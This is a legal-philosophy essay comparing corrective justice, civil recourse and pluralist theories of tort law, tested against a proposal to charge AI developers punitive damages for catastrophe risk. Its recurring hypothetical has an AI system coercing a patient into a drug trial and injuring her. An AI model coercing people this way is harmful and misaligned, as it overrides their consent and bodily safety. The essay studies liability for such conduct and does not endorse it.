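Coleman sets out most of this answer himself and admits that it puts his side "on the defensive". He then objects to each part of it. The law could pay anyone to sue, so the need for enforcers does not explain why victims in particular should do so. If inspectors could catch careless drivers more cheaply, economists would have no reason to keep the victim's suit. The law can also influence people without bringing them into a lawsuit, since drivers who read about a judgment can adjust their behaviour. The economists' remaining argument is the cost of searching, and on their account courts should bring in more outsiders as that cost falls.

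Some economists would go further than Coleman on the victim's payment. Friedman, in *Justice vs Efficiency*, points out that victims can often reduce their own risks, for instance by staying out of bad neighbourhoods at night, and that full compensation would leave them no reason to do so. He concludes that in a wide range of cases the efficient rule is to give the money to anyone except the victim or the wrongdoer. Paying victims to sue is still useful because they usually know that they were hurt and have much of the evidence, but Posner's side must weigh that benefit against the lost precautions.

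Economists can also point out that courts sometimes depart from the two-party pattern. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy, and nobody could tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let the plaintiff recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. An economist sees a court adapting its methods to the problem. Coleman says a corrective justice theorist has to regard such cases as mistakes or, in a few instances, justified exceptions.

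Posner still gave little weight to the two-party structure in his 2013 essay *Instrumental and Noninstrumental Theories of Tort Law*, published in an Indiana Law Journal symposium on civil recourse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that everything in a tort case happens in court and at the plaintiff's initiative, but does not think we learn anything important about tort law from this.

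The reply about incentives explains why a legislature interested only in deterrence might create something like tort law, but it explains much less about how courts reason once a suit is under way. If the plaintiff's role were to enforce the law in return for damages, courts should hear a suit from a cyclist with good evidence that a texting motorist narrowly missed him, but they turn him away. On that view, courts should also raise damages when many careless motorists escape liability, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. Instead they ask what this defendant did to this plaintiff and how much harm it caused him.

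Punitive damages fit poorly with both the economic and the corrective justice accounts of tort law. American courts reserve them for malice or recklessness, which is not the economists' test, and a theorist who thinks tort law is only about repair cannot justify them.

On one reading of the dispute, both sides could be right. Johnson thinks that Coleman and Weinrib are describing the concepts that make up a tort, while Posner is asking what tort law does and why it has lasted. Landes and Posner were willing to assume that tort law exists to do corrective justice, but they said one would still have to ask why the law treats some conduct as wrongful and not other conduct, and that the answer might be economic. Coleman replies that explaining a practice by its useful effects requires a mechanism linking the effects to the practice, as natural selection does in biology, and that economists have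 not supplied one. Johnson disagrees and thinks Posner has given a fairly detailed causal account.

### From explaining tort law to objecting to reform

Weil can accept nearly all of Coleman's argument because Weil is proposing to change tort law, and a reform doesn't have to explain the law as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that economic analysis is most instructive as a theory for reformers.

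An objection based on the structure of tort suits needs a further premise about what the state may do, and Coleman supplies one. A court that awards damages uses force, or the threat of it, to take one person's money and give it to another. Coleman describes the view that it may do so only within the limits of justice. On the stronger version of this view, tort law's only legitimate purpose is to do justice between the parties. On the weaker version, tort law may pursue other purposes as long as it does not violate corrective justice. Coleman held something like the weaker version in 1988. He thought people had designed tort law to serve various ends and could go on adapting it.

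Weinrib objects to departures from the two-party structure for a different reason. Coleman reports him as holding that tort law has no purpose beyond being tort law, so a court that stretches tort concepts makes a conceptual mistake, whatever good comes of it. Coleman thinks this leaves out what most people want to know. He compares Weinrib's argument to an old one about punishing the innocent. Some utilitarians said their theory could never justify it because punishment, by definition, is something the state does to the guilty. That did not settle whether the state should lock up innocent people under another name. Similarly, showing that Weil's award would not really be tort damages does not show that courts should refuse to make it. Weinrib does not claim that it does, and he accepts that if we dislike what private law can do, we are free to abolish it and do something else.

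The distortion claim therefore depends more on Coleman's premise than on Weinrib's definition. For the claim to succeed, making the company pay this money to this plaintiff must be unjust to the company, not merely conceptually untidy.

### Who has a claim when the danger has passed

Weinrib, Coleman and Ripstein built their theories around ordinary wrongs such as careless driving, so we have to infer what they imply about AI catastrophe. Weil's drug trial example is a good test of them. Under his formula, a patient whom the AI system coerced into the trial and who suffered $1 million in injuries would receive another $1.35 billion for two disasters that never happened, one that would have killed a million people and one that would have killed everyone.

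The company wronged the patient on any of the three theories, assuming the law holds it responsible for what its system did. The company took her health, her earnings while she was ill, and her say over what went into her body. It owes her $1 million, or whatever a court decides these losses are worth.

It is much less clear that the company wronged everybody else. Under negligence law it did not, because they suffered no injury. Coleman (2012), in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, distinguishes the demand that someone who owes you a duty of care take your interests properly into account from the demand that he not harm you through carelessness. He thinks tort suits rest mainly on the second. The company may have ignored the first demand for eight billion people, but they still had everything they had before once the danger passed. Ripstein would also have trouble finding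 a wrong here, since nobody touched their bodies or their property.

A defender of the award could borrow Weinrib's example of a trespasser who wrongs a landowner without causing him any loss. Perhaps gambling with someone's life is a similar wrong, even if no harm results. Courts would have to recognise a new tort. If they did, and valued a life at $10 million, each person's claim would be worth $10 for the one in a million chance of extinction, plus about 13 cents for the risk of the smaller disaster, spread evenly over the world's population.

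So even if a new tort of endangerment awarded the full expected value of the harm, the patient's own claim would rise from $1 million to about $1,000,010. The other $1.35 billion consists of other people's ten-dollar claims, which they did not assign to her, and she will not pass the money on. Her position is a little like that of the woman on the platform in *Palsgraf*, who could not base a claim on the railway's carelessness towards another passenger. But the patient has a valid claim of her own and wants to add everyone else's to it.

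Suppose a routine software fault also caused someone $1 million of injuries. Under Weil's weighting and the figures used earlier, that victim would receive $270 million in punitive damages, a fifth of what the patient receives, because accidents like his are less closely related to catastrophes. An economist has a good reason for treating the two victims differently. But if the only question is what the company did to each of them, and the injuries are equally bad, a statistical link between one kind of accident and catastrophe seems irrelevant to what either is owed.

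Coleman's 2012 article has a similar example. He was answering Ariel Porat, a law and economics scholar who wanted courts to bring damages into line with the risks they consider when deciding whether someone was negligent. A man rushing a wounded passenger to hospital hits a pedestrian. By driving so fast, he increased the risk to pedestrians by 500 and reduced the risk to his passenger by 400. On Porat's principle, he should pay a fifth of the pedestrian's loss, because he increased the total risk by only 100. Coleman thinks he should pay all of it, because what he owes depends on what he did to the pedestrian, regardless of the good he did his passenger.

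If benefits to strangers cannot reduce a victim's damages, it is hard to see how dangers to strangers could increase them. AI companies might like that conclusion, but they would also have to accept that a developer whose system injured a patient could not seek lower damages on the ground that the same system had helped to cure thousands of others.

Porat also suggested that courts might do better to set damages by multiplying the harm by the probability that the defendant caused it. A doctor who was 10% likely to have caused a loss of 1,000 would pay 100. Coleman replies that a 10% chance is not a good reason to believe that the doctor caused any harm. He compares the rule to giving a suspect a fraction of a prison sentence based on the probability that he is guilty. He accepts that such a rule may be fine for taxes, licence fees or prices.

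Weil's N, the expected harm from catastrophes, looks a lot like one of those prices. One difference is that Porat's patients really had failed to recover and only the cause was in doubt, whereas everyone knows that the catastrophe did not happen. If Coleman would not let a court charge 10% of a real loss to someone who probably did not cause it, he would presumably object at least as much to charging for a loss that nobody suffered.

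Sending the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, as Weil suggests legislatures might do, would prevent the patient's windfall. But on Weinrib's account, a judge may take from the wrongdoer only what he is restoring to the victim, so the company could still ask why a court hearing the patient's claim should take the money at all. The answer would have to be that taking it discourages dangerous conduct, which may be an excellent reason for a fine but has nothing to do with the patient.

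How much this should count against the plan depends on which version of the premise about state power one accepts. On the stronger version, the punitive award is unjust because it does not repair anything the company did to the patient. On the weaker version, corrective justice only limits what tort law may do for other reasons. A defender of the plan can then say that the patient gets her $1 million in full, so no wrongful loss goes unrepaired. The critic must then show that the extra charge itself wrongs the company, which will be difficult if a legislature announced the charge beforehand and the company chose to release the system anyway.

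### Deterrence as a welcome effect

Corrective justice theorists do not object to deterrence as such. Coleman says nobody denies that making wrongdoers pay affects how people behave. But he argues that a court orders payment because the defendant wrongfully caused the loss, and would have the same reason to order it if nobody's behaviour changed. Suppose the company in the drug trial has since given up AI. An economist, reasoning that the patients' injuries can't be undone, would make the company pay in order to deter other companies, whereas Coleman would make it pay because it owes the patients compensation for wrongfully injuring them.

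The corrective justice view has trouble when ordinary compensation deters too little. If the patients' injuries total $50 million, a company worth $50 billion will hardly notice the bill. A corrective justice theorist can regret this and want it fixed, but cannot justify increasing the patients' damages to make up the difference. A duty of repair is also no use against extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

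Compulsory insurance raises fewer difficulties, at least when it covers ordinary compensation. No one can serve another person's prison sentence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone else can pay a person's tort debts, and that the law often requires drivers to insure against them. Requiring AI developers to insure too would make the patients more likely to receive what the company owes them. It would be better still if the insurer refused to cover a system that coerces people into drug trials.

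## The civil recourse view

Civil recourse theorists think that a wrong gives the victim a power to make the wrongdoer pay, and that the wrongdoer has no legal duty to pay until she uses it. Suppose one of the patients in the drug trial never sues because she would rather forget the whole thing. On this view, the company never has a legal duty to pay her. On the corrective justice view, it has owed her $1 million since the day its system injured her, whether or not she sues.

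Benjamin Zipursky, a law professor at Fordham, set out this theory in a 1998 article and has developed it with John Goldberg of Harvard, most fully in their book *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). They hold that tort law forbids certain ways of treating people, such as hitting, defaming or carelessly injuring them. It also gives the victim a power to seek redress in court from whoever is responsible, which she may choose not to use.

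### What a judgment lets the victim do

Zipursky (2003), in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, explains the power with an example in which someone carelessly breaks your fence and the repair costs $200. You may not take the money from his wallet or bank account. But if you sue him and win, and he still refuses to pay, the judgment permits you to take $200 worth of his property through the official procedures. Zipursky compares the judgment with a criminal sentence, which permits the state to lock someone up whether or not he has a duty to stay in his cell.

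The $200 ends up in the same place either way, but Zipursky finds evidence for the distinction in the period before judgment. Someone who misses a payment under a contract has already broken the law, and interest runs from the date the payment fell due. An insurer that refuses a valid claim can face extra liability for refusing. But a person who has committed a tort may wait for the victim to sue, even if he knows he will lose, and courts do not penalise him for waiting. The contrast is less tidy than Zipursky makes it, because tort remedies, as he mentions, often include interest for the time before judgment, which looks rather like a charge for paying late.

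The distinction helps him answer the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's complaint that a moment's carelessness can leave someone owing a fortune. In Zipursky's example, a lawyer called Smothers invites her team to dinner and does not shovel her snowy driveway properly. Her colleague Jones slips and tears a knee ligament. His medical bills, lost wages, pain and other losses come to $555,000. Zipursky doubts that anyone would think badly of Smothers for not offering that sum unasked, or that Jones would expect her to. If tort law enforced people's moral duties of repair, the figure would be hard to explain. On his account, it is the amount Jones may recover if he sues, and she may morally owe much less. This helps explain the size of the award, but it does less to justify it, because Smothers loses $555,000 on either view.

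Victims can also ask for remedies other than compensation. Courts order people to stop polluting a neighbour's land, to remove a libel from a public record, or to release a prisoner they are holding unlawfully. Zipursky concludes that the right to sue comes first and that the remedy, usually compensation, is a separate question. He thinks victims of wilful wrongs are sometimes entitled to more than compensation.

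A corrective justice theorist could accept most of this. In *Corrective Justice for Civil Recourse Theorists* (2011), Hershovitz calls it "undeniably true" that tort is a system of civil recourse. He could still say that the patient has her power *because* the company owes her repair. In *Civil Recourse Revisited* (2011), Goldberg and Zipursky replied to him and a dozen other commentators and continued to defend their theory against corrective justice. Zipursky's best argument is that many people who suffer a loss through someone else's tort have no power to sue over it.

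### Mrs Palsgraf and the wrong to somebody else

The standard example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case in which a woman was hurt when another passenger's fireworks exploded. Judge Cardozo held that she had to show "a violation of her own right", and that the railroad's carelessness towards the other passenger did not violate any right of hers.

Zipursky finds that the same rule applies even when the injury, unlike the one in that freak accident, was easy to foresee. If a newspaper defames a man and his wife suffers for it, she cannot sue for defamation, because the article was not about her. A lender who loses money because a fraudster deceived the borrower has no claim for fraud. When a surgeon's carelessness disfigures a child, Zipursky says, the parents cannot recover for their own trauma, although any surgeon could predict it. He calls this requirement "substantive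 standing", meaning that the plaintiff must be the person whom the defendant wronged, as the particular tort defines that wrong.

These cases are awkward for a theory on which people must repair the losses they wrongfully cause. Coleman replies that a loss counts as the defendant's fault only if it falls within the risks that made his conduct wrong. Zipursky answers with the example of a careless steamroller driver who crushes a man's leg. The man recovers his lost wages, even though the danger to his wages is not what made the driving wrong. Weinrib is less vulnerable to this objection, because he too makes the plaintiff's own right the test.

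Zipursky explains the rule through the grammar of wrongs. The verb "batter" needs a victim as its object, whereas a sentence can say that someone committed arson without naming a victim. He calls rules against wrongs like battery relational, and tort law consists of such rules. A relational duty can still be owed to a great many people. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Cardozo held that a carmaker owed care to the people who used its cars, whether or not they had a contract with it. So the theory allows an AI developer to owe a duty of care to everyone in the world.

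But the developer breaches such a duty only by injuring someone. Zipursky and Ripstein describe tort duties as "duties of non-injury", which a person does not breach merely by endangering others, so a motorist who texts while driving but hits nobody has not breached one.

### Why victims are not private inspectors

Posner treats tort plaintiffs as private attorneys general, and Mrs Palsgraf would have suited that role. She had seen the accident, she had a strong motive to sue, and her suit would have given railways a reason to handle packages more carefully. A court that wanted plaintiffs to enforce safety standards would have had little reason to reject her claim on the ground that the staff had been careless towards somebody else.

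Economists can reply that courts have to limit who can sue, and that allowing only the most direct victims to do so keeps litigation costs down. Zipursky knows that they have sophisticated explanations of this kind, in which a rule that looks inefficient is the best available or a leftover from history. He objects that such an explanation, even if correct, leaves out what the law is. Judges reason from the wrong done to a particular plaintiff to her right to a remedy. He compares a theory that covers only the effects of their decisions to an interpretation of a statute that ignores its text.

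Zipursky thinks that if state attorneys general took over all negligence suits and kept the money, a system of regulatory enforcement, perhaps a good one, would have replaced tort law. The victim would no longer decide whether anyone had to answer for what happened to her. A tort victim has the right to accept an apology and not sue, but an inspector who overlooks a dangerous factory because the owner has apologised is failing at her job.

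Economists tend to treat damages as a price, so that a company may cause harm as long as it pays. Zipursky thinks tort law prohibits the harmful conduct, so a company that set aside $50 million for the patients its system was likely to coerce would still not be allowed to coerce them.

None of this makes deterrence improper. Zipursky says that tort law has many effects, a lot of them good, and that judges may consider them when deciding whether to revise a rule. His theory, like Coleman's argument from the structure of tort suits, describes the law as it is, so it cannot by itself rule out a reform like Weil's.

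Zipursky has sometimes gone further. In a talk in January 2012, he discussed a suit by Mississippi residents against dozens of energy companies, which claimed that the companies' emissions had made Hurricane Katrina worse. He thought the case was easy to dismiss and warned against bending tort law out of shape to deal with social problems of that size. That warning sounds very close to the distortion claim, but his description of the law gives no reason for it.

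### Is recourse a polite word for revenge?

A plaintiff who is neither collecting a debt nor acting for the public may seem to be simply taking revenge. Gabriel Mendlow raised this suspicion in "Is Tort Law a Form of Institutionalized Revenge?", a paper for a 2011 symposium on civil recourse theory in the Florida State University Law Review.

Zipursky had already conceded part of the point in 2003. He wrote that people who sue often want to "get even", and that tort law gives them a civil alternative. He compares tort law with self-defence. The state generally forbids violence but lets a person under attack fight back, using only as much force as the attack calls for. It also generally forbids taking other people's property but lets the victim of a wrong take some from the wrongdoer, ordinarily only what she needs to be restored. She has to go through a court, under rules set beforehand,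 and she receives money or an order.

Zipursky also denies that his theory depends on wrongdoers deserving to suffer. Nor does it require the state to believe that the world is better whenever a plaintiff collects. He therefore avoids a problem for corrective justice theorists, who have to explain why a court should restore a billionaire's wealth without asking whether he ought to have had it. On Zipursky's account, the court lets the billionaire act against someone who wronged him and takes no view on whether he should do so.

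The reply rebuts the view of tort law as orderly mob justice, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of why a sheriff should seize the defendant's car. The seizure is public force, and it is unclear why the state should help if it need not think the transfer just. Civil recourse theorists answer that a state that forbids people to settle scores themselves owes them another way to respond. In 2003, however, Zipursky said that he was explaining this principle and would not try to justify it beyond showing its appeal.

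### Medical AI and the no-fault fund

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Peter Sie (2025) uses the theory to argue against a proposed liability rule for AI. The paper considers patients injured when doctors rely on AI systems, especially in radiology. For example, a system might miss a tumour on a scan even though the developer tested it properly, the hospital had good reason to buy it, and the radiologist read its output with reasonable care. The patient is worse off, but it is hard to say who was careless.

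Many scholars would deal with this through strict enterprise liability, which makes the businesses that supply a product pay for the injuries it causes, even if they were not careless. Sie thinks this goes beyond the proper scope of tort law. On the civil recourse view, a tort is a breach of a duty the defendant owed to the victim. If the patient cannot show that anyone breached a duty to her, nobody has committed a tort against her. A court that made the developer pay would be using tort law to compensate and deter, which would undermine its real purpose.

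*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* is an example of the approach he opposes. In its economic analysis, the best liability rule depends on what can be proved from the medical record, not on whether anybody wronged the patient. If the record separates the system's mistakes from the patient's failure to follow advice, liability can be limited to the mistakes. If it cannot, a payment that gives the developer a reason to take care also protects the patient from the results of her own behaviour. Depending on the record, the best rule might be strict liability, negligence or no liability at all.

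Sie accepts that leaving her with nothing seems harsh. He proposes a no-fault fund modelled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an American scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. Patients would avoid the difficulty of proving fault, and fear of liability would not discourage companies from building useful systems. His argument for the fund does not depend on his argument about tort law. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett had already argued in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation over negligence suits.

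Sie's argument against strict enterprise liability also goes further than the theory he relies on. Zipursky counts injuring someone with a defective product as a legal wrong even if the seller was diligent, and he sets truly strict liability aside as rare and needing separate analysis. If courts treat medical AI as a product, a patient injured by a defective system could have a good civil recourse claim. Sie's argument is strongest against making companies pay when the system was not defective and nobody was careless.

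If a fund replaced the right to sue, patients who do have a claim would also lose the ability to call the developer to account. Even people who think about tort law in terms of justice can disagree about how much that matters. Dagan and Dorfman (2022), in *From Civil Recourse to Class Action*, argue that a private right to sue is sometimes valuable in itself and sometimes only a means to justice. Where it is only a means, they think other devices may serve instead. A patient who wants her treatment paid for may be content with a cheque from a fund, while one whom an AI system lied to and coerced may want to take the company to court.

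### When no fund is large enough

Goldberg, Zipursky and Sie were not writing about AI catastrophe, so their theory's implications for it have to be inferred. The half of Sie's argument that offers a remedy does not carry over to AI catastrophe. The vaccine programme has paid out a little over $5 billion since the late 1980s. The $10 trillion bill for a million deaths would be about two thousand times as much, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate.

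A more basic problem than the size of the fund is that a catastrophe hurts everyone at once, leaving no uninjured majority to pay. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a federal compensation scheme for physical injuries from AI, modelled on workers' compensation. One of his conditions is that the remaining risk be idiosyncratic and insurable, meaning that injuries should fall on different people at different times, so that many small contributions can pay for the few who get hurt.

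Sie also wants a fund partly because it would relieve developers of the fear of being sued. That is reasonable for a system that reads scans better than most radiologists and occasionally misses a tumour, but it would be odd to offer the same relief to a company whose system might kill a million people.

The other half of his argument, about what tort law is for, applies quite well here and leads to much the same result as corrective justice. The coerced patient may respond to what the company did to her, but the people it only endangered have no power to sue, and she cannot sue on their behalf.

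A plaintiff's freedom not to sue also creates a difficulty for Weil's plan. Suppose a court would award her the $1.35 billion that his formula allows, but she accepts $100 million from the company to drop the case. On the civil recourse view she has done nothing wrong, since the claim was hers to give up. But the company then avoids most of the charge for endangering the human race, and nobody else had a say. Most plaintiffs with good lawyers would hold out for more. Even so, it is strange to make a public safeguard depend on a power that its owner may use, sell or forget about.

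The theory does leave room for injunctions, which the duty of repair cannot easily explain. Zipursky says that a court may grant one against a tort that has not happened yet. The patient might ask a court to order the company to withdraw the system before it coerced her again. If the court agreed, everyone else would be safer too, without anyone collecting money on their behalf. But injunctions are of limited use against catastrophe, because she would have to persuade the judge that she was likely to be injured again, and a one in a million chance of dying along with everybody else would hardly be enough.

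Civil recourse theory therefore leaves the prevention of catastrophe mostly to other parts of the law. Someone who shares Sie's reasons for protecting tort law can still, as he does, ask a legislature for a scheme outside it, but that scheme would have to make developers more careful.

### Calabresi's charge that tort law does more than one thing

Guido Calabresi, the judge and scholar who helped found the economic analysis of accidents, thinks civil recourse theory is neat because it leaves out most of tort law. He made this criticism in "Civil Recourse Theory's Reductionism", a 2013 article in an Indiana Law Journal symposium. He returned to it in *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (2014), where he complains that some theorists treat the private side of tort law as the only side that matters. He calls them the "Colebergzurkys", after Coleman, Goldberg and Zipursky.

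In Calabresi's account, a society can decide in several ways when something may pass from one person to another. Contract law requires both people to agree. Criminal law and regulation work by command. Tort law lets one person's decision impose a loss on another, as when a driver takes a risk and hits a cyclist, but makes that person pay an amount the community sets. The amount need not match what the victim would have accepted in a bargain, and a community that wants less of the conduct can set it higher. The account therefore easily accommodates a plan like Weil's.

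Calabresi believes that this public part of tort law would survive even if victims never sued injurers, and he gives New Zealand's public insurance scheme as an example. Goldberg and Zipursky would say that New Zealand abolished this part of tort law and replaced it with something else. The disagreement is partly about what "tort law" means, and a legislature can't judge from either definition whether New Zealand chose well.

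He accepts that once a community has settled its rules, people come to rely on them, and someone whose injurer never has to answer to her loses something real. But he thinks a community may decide that the burden of protecting this private interest is too great, or find another way to honour it.

His most damaging criticism is that nobody can tell what counts as a wrong without looking at the public side. The two camps disagree about *Lauer v. City of New York*, which New York's highest court decided in 2000. A medical examiner wrongly reported that a three-year-old boy had been the victim of a homicide, then failed to correct the report after learning the death was natural. The police kept investigating until a newspaper exposed the mistake. The court held that the city owed the boy's father no duty, partly because it worried about the effects of allowing such claims. Goldberg thinks the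 father had an obvious grievance and that the court should have focused on what the examiner did to him. Calabresi replied that the case shows how little civil recourse has to do with deciding who owes a duty to whom, because courts decide that by considering matters such as deterrence and who can best bear the loss.

In *Civil Recourse Defended*, Zipursky and Goldberg (2013) answer their critics by saying they have never denied that tort law is valuable partly for the policies it furthers. They take concepts such as duty seriously because courts use them to settle practical questions, and they point to their own work on causation, product liability, fraud and privacy. They argue that anyone who wants tort law to do more good first needs an accurate account of its rules.

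This is a fair answer to the claim that they think tort law has only one effect, but it does less to explain what makes something a civil wrong. Catherine Sharkey, reviewing *Recognizing Wrongs*, thought a convincing account of this was still missing. She drew on the economists' idea of the cheapest cost avoider to provide one, at least for modern torts such as product liability. In 2022, Calabresi and Smith discussed her exchange with Goldberg and Zipursky in *On Tort Law's Dualisms*.

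The gap matters a great deal for AI, because the theory does not settle whether courts or legislatures should start to treat endangerment as a wrong. Carmakers had no general duty of care to the people who drove their cars until judges like Cardozo recognised one. A court asked to recognise endangering strangers' lives as a wrong would want to know how large the risk was, what the public gained from the technology, and whether developers would change their behaviour. Calabresi suggests in *Toward A Unified Theory of Torts* that tort law has always considered both what people do to each other and what works for society, and that each way of thinking has shaped the other over the centuries.

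## Views on which tort law may serve both justice and deterrence

Like Calabresi, Gary Schwartz of UCLA thought tort law can properly serve both justice and deterrence, and he argued for combining them in a 1997 Texas Law Review article, "Mixed Theories of Tort Law". If this pluralist view is right, a court that considers deterrence is not distorting tort law, and the objection to Weil's plan has to be more specific. Pluralists disagree, however, about where in tort law deterrence may play a role.

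### Preventing injustice as well as repairing it

In *Deterrence and Corrective Justice*, a tribute written after Schwartz's death, Weinrib (2002) sets out Schwartz's view. Schwartz started from a belief many corrective justice theorists hold, that injuring someone through negligence is unjust. That explains why the injurer should pay afterwards. But if the prospect of paying makes people more careful, fewer of them will commit the injustice. Schwartz concluded that tort law's success as a deterrent "should be of keen interest to corrective justice analysts". Economists could also find a use for corrective justice, since every tort is a failure of deterrence and somebody has to enforce the rules.

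Weinrib points out that these suggestions do not form a single theory. For an economist who accepts Schwartz's invitation, corrective justice is only a procedure, a suit between victim and injurer that enforces rules chosen for their effects. For a corrective justice theorist, justice determines the rules, and deterrence means getting people to obey them. Suppose two judges who both claimed to believe in justice and deterrence heard the case of the patient in the drug trial. The judge who chose rules for their effects might award her the extra $1.35 billion, while the other would award her $1 million and hope that this was enough to deter other developers.

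Weinrib agrees with Schwartz on the second judge's terms. He objects to deterrence as a reason for a particular rule, such as the standard of care or the test for causation. But a legal system also publishes its rules and attaches consequences to breaking them, partly so that people will obey. Weinrib accepts deterrence as a purpose here, once corrective justice has settled what counts as a wrong and what the wrongdoer owes. He admits that this will give little comfort to economists.

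Weinrib takes his model from Kant. A shipwrecked sailor saves himself by pushing another man off a plank, and the other man drowns. Kant thought that this was wrong but that no court should punish it, because the threat of execution later cannot outweigh the certainty of drowning now. One critic replied that the law could threaten something worse than execution. Weinrib answers that the nature of the wrong determines the penalty before anyone asks whether that penalty will deter. If a legislature made the sailor's sentence more gruesome to frighten other sailors, it would be treating him merely as a means.

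Weil's award resembles the more gruesome sentence, because the company owes the patient only $1 million for what it did to her and the remaining $1.35 billion is meant to influence developers. But the comparison is not decisive, because Kant was writing about punishment. Weil could answer that he is setting a price, or that endangering eight billion people is a wrong grave enough to deserve an enormous penalty. Weinrib would then presumably ask whom the company wronged, since the patient is only one of the eight billion.

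Some economists would deliberately cut the link between the parties. Weinrib mentions a proposal by Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che to "decouple" damages, so that the defendant pays more than the victim lost while the victim receives less. Weil's suggestion to send punitive damages to an AI safety fund would have a similar effect.

### Gardner on what corrective justice leaves out

John Gardner, who was Professor of Jurisprudence at Oxford, agreed with Weinrib that nobody can make sense of tort law without corrective justice, but he thought it was only part of the explanation. In *What is Tort Law For?*, Gardner (2011) argues that Coleman and Weinrib are both wrong to try to prove that corrective justice is a complete answer to what tort law is for. Coleman says that a theorist need not add anything to that answer, while Weinrib says that a theorist cannot add anything to it.

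Defenders of corrective justice are arguing against economists who believe they can account for all of tort law without it. A complete account that leaves out deterrence would not refute the economists, since both accounts might work. To refute them, defenders would have to show that every complete account includes corrective justice, whatever else it includes. Gardner defends this claim, which leaves room for tort law to have other purposes.

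Gardner also has a narrower idea of justice than most people. He thinks principles of justice settle who gets how much of what, and why. Corrective justice covers the cases in which something should go back from one person to another. He imagines someone telling a woman whom the secret police have tortured that her treatment was unjust. She might well reply that this misses the point, because her complaint is that the police should not have tortured anybody, not that they picked the wrong person.

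The patient could say much the same about the AI system that coerced her. Psarras and Steel (2023), in *Private Law and Practical Reason*, a collection of essays on Gardner's work, report that Gardner thought many of the duties in tort law were not principles of justice. He also saw some distributive justice in tort law, because many people have moral claims to repair and a legal system has to decide which of them will get a right to sue.

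Gardner explained the duty to repair by what he called the continuity thesis. Suppose a father promises to take his children to the beach on Saturday, and an emergency stops him. His reasons for taking them still apply, so he should do the next best thing, such as going another day. In the same way, a motorist who has broken a cyclist's leg can no longer fully comply with his reasons for not hurting her, but he can come closer by paying for her treatment. The abstract of *What is tort law for?* presents this as at least part of the case for corrective justice, and adds that it leaves some of tort law unexplained.

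Gardner's thesis has a fairly clear implication for the drug trial, although he was not writing about AI. The company had reasons not to make the patient ill, and paying her $1 million is now the closest it can come to acting on them. It also had reasons not to endanger everyone else. The next best way to act on those reasons is presumably to withdraw the system, find out why it behaved as it did, and warn other developers. Paying the patient another $1.35 billion does nothing for those other people, but paying for safety research might. The continuity thesis therefore suits Weil's safety fund better than it suits a huge award to one plaintiff.

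But this is not a strong argument for the fund. Critics object that the thesis gives wrongdoing no special importance, because it applies whenever someone fails to act on a good reason. Many good reasons, including most reasons to be generous, do not entitle a court to make anyone pay.

### Keating on avoiding harm before repairing it

Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, starts with the interests that tort law protects, and in his book *Reasonableness and Risk* he treats physical safety as the most important of them. In his view, tort law is meant first to prevent injuries, and damages are a second-best response when injuries occur.

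Part of his reason is that money cannot repair the most serious injuries. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, describes this as the central problem that Keating's 2023 article on irreparable injury addresses. Repair is one of tort law's main goals, but in many cases it falls short.

If avoiding harm comes first, tort law is only one way to achieve it. *Who are the Bearers of Tort Law's Duties?* (Stone, 2024) explains that Keating sees tort law and safety regulation as continuous. Keating thinks some parts of tort law could be replaced entirely by regulation combined with social insurance, as has happened in New Zealand. For injuries at work, the most important question is whether tort law or workers' compensation, together with safety rules, does more to keep workers safe. Keating still thinks that ordinary negligence law expresses what individuals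 owe one another.

Extinction is the extreme case of an injury that money cannot repair, so Keating's approach seems to suit AI catastrophe better than theories that start from a completed injury. The eight billion people the company endangered had an urgent interest in staying alive, whether or not anybody could sue. But the approach would support Weil's award only if nothing else protected people better.

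Keating would not fully agree with the economists either. In Weil's example, the risk the company imposed on the world had an expected cost of $80 billion. If its product was worth $90 billion to the public, an economist who cared only about the totals would let the company proceed. Someone who thinks physical safety is especially urgent would want to know whether the $90 billion came from curing diseases or from better video games.

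Stone worries that Keating may have slipped into a "utilitarianism of rights", which would treat rights violations as something to minimise. Keating describes his theory as deontological. In *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, Slavny applies that term to views on which good results are not all that matters. If holding one blameless developer liable would frighten ten others into preventing a hundred injuries, someone who only wanted to minimise violations would have to approve. If Keating would not, he must think the developer has its own claim to fair treatment, which limits what courts may do for the sake of safety.

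Stone's own solution is to treat a tort suit as a way for two people to work out what justice requires of them when the answer is unclear. She thinks this explains why the law lets them settle on almost any terms they like, since the authority to decide an uncertain question should belong to the people whose rights depend on the answer.

Stone does not apply this to AI, but it helps explain why it seemed so odd that the patient could drop a $1.35 billion claim in return for $100 million. She and the company can decide between themselves what it owes her for coercing her. But the amount of extinction risk a company may impose affects everyone's rights, so on Stone's principle the two of them should not decide it in a private settlement.

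In 2025 a fellow pluralist objected that Keating makes tort law too easy to replace. If there is value in people being able to hold each other to account as equals, something would be lost by replacing tort suits with a fund, even if everybody ended up safer. The critic also disagreed with Keating that businesses under strict liability have a duty only to pay for the harm they cause, because a good reason to run a risk does not justify injuring somebody.

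The point about accountability is a good one, and it supports letting the patient sue. But it does little to help the company, because it gives no reason why a court that has upheld her claim cannot also consider everyone else's safety.

### From what tort law is to what it may be used for

Purists think that justice between the parties is the only proper purpose of tort law. Like Coleman and Zipursky, they cannot rule out Weil's plan just by interpreting the law correctly. They also have to show why courts or legislatures should keep the law as it is.

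Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for its war with France, and anyone who called it a war tax then would have been right. It did not follow that later governments would be wrong to spend the money on hospitals, or would misunderstand income tax by doing so. A case against that spending would have to come from an argument about hospitals or taxation rather than from the history of the tax.

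Coleman says he is explaining tort law, not justifying it. Gardner replies that explaining something by the reasons for it already justifies it, at least conditionally. On Gardner's reading, Coleman's view is that tort law would be justified if the principles of corrective justice were sound and nothing outweighed them.

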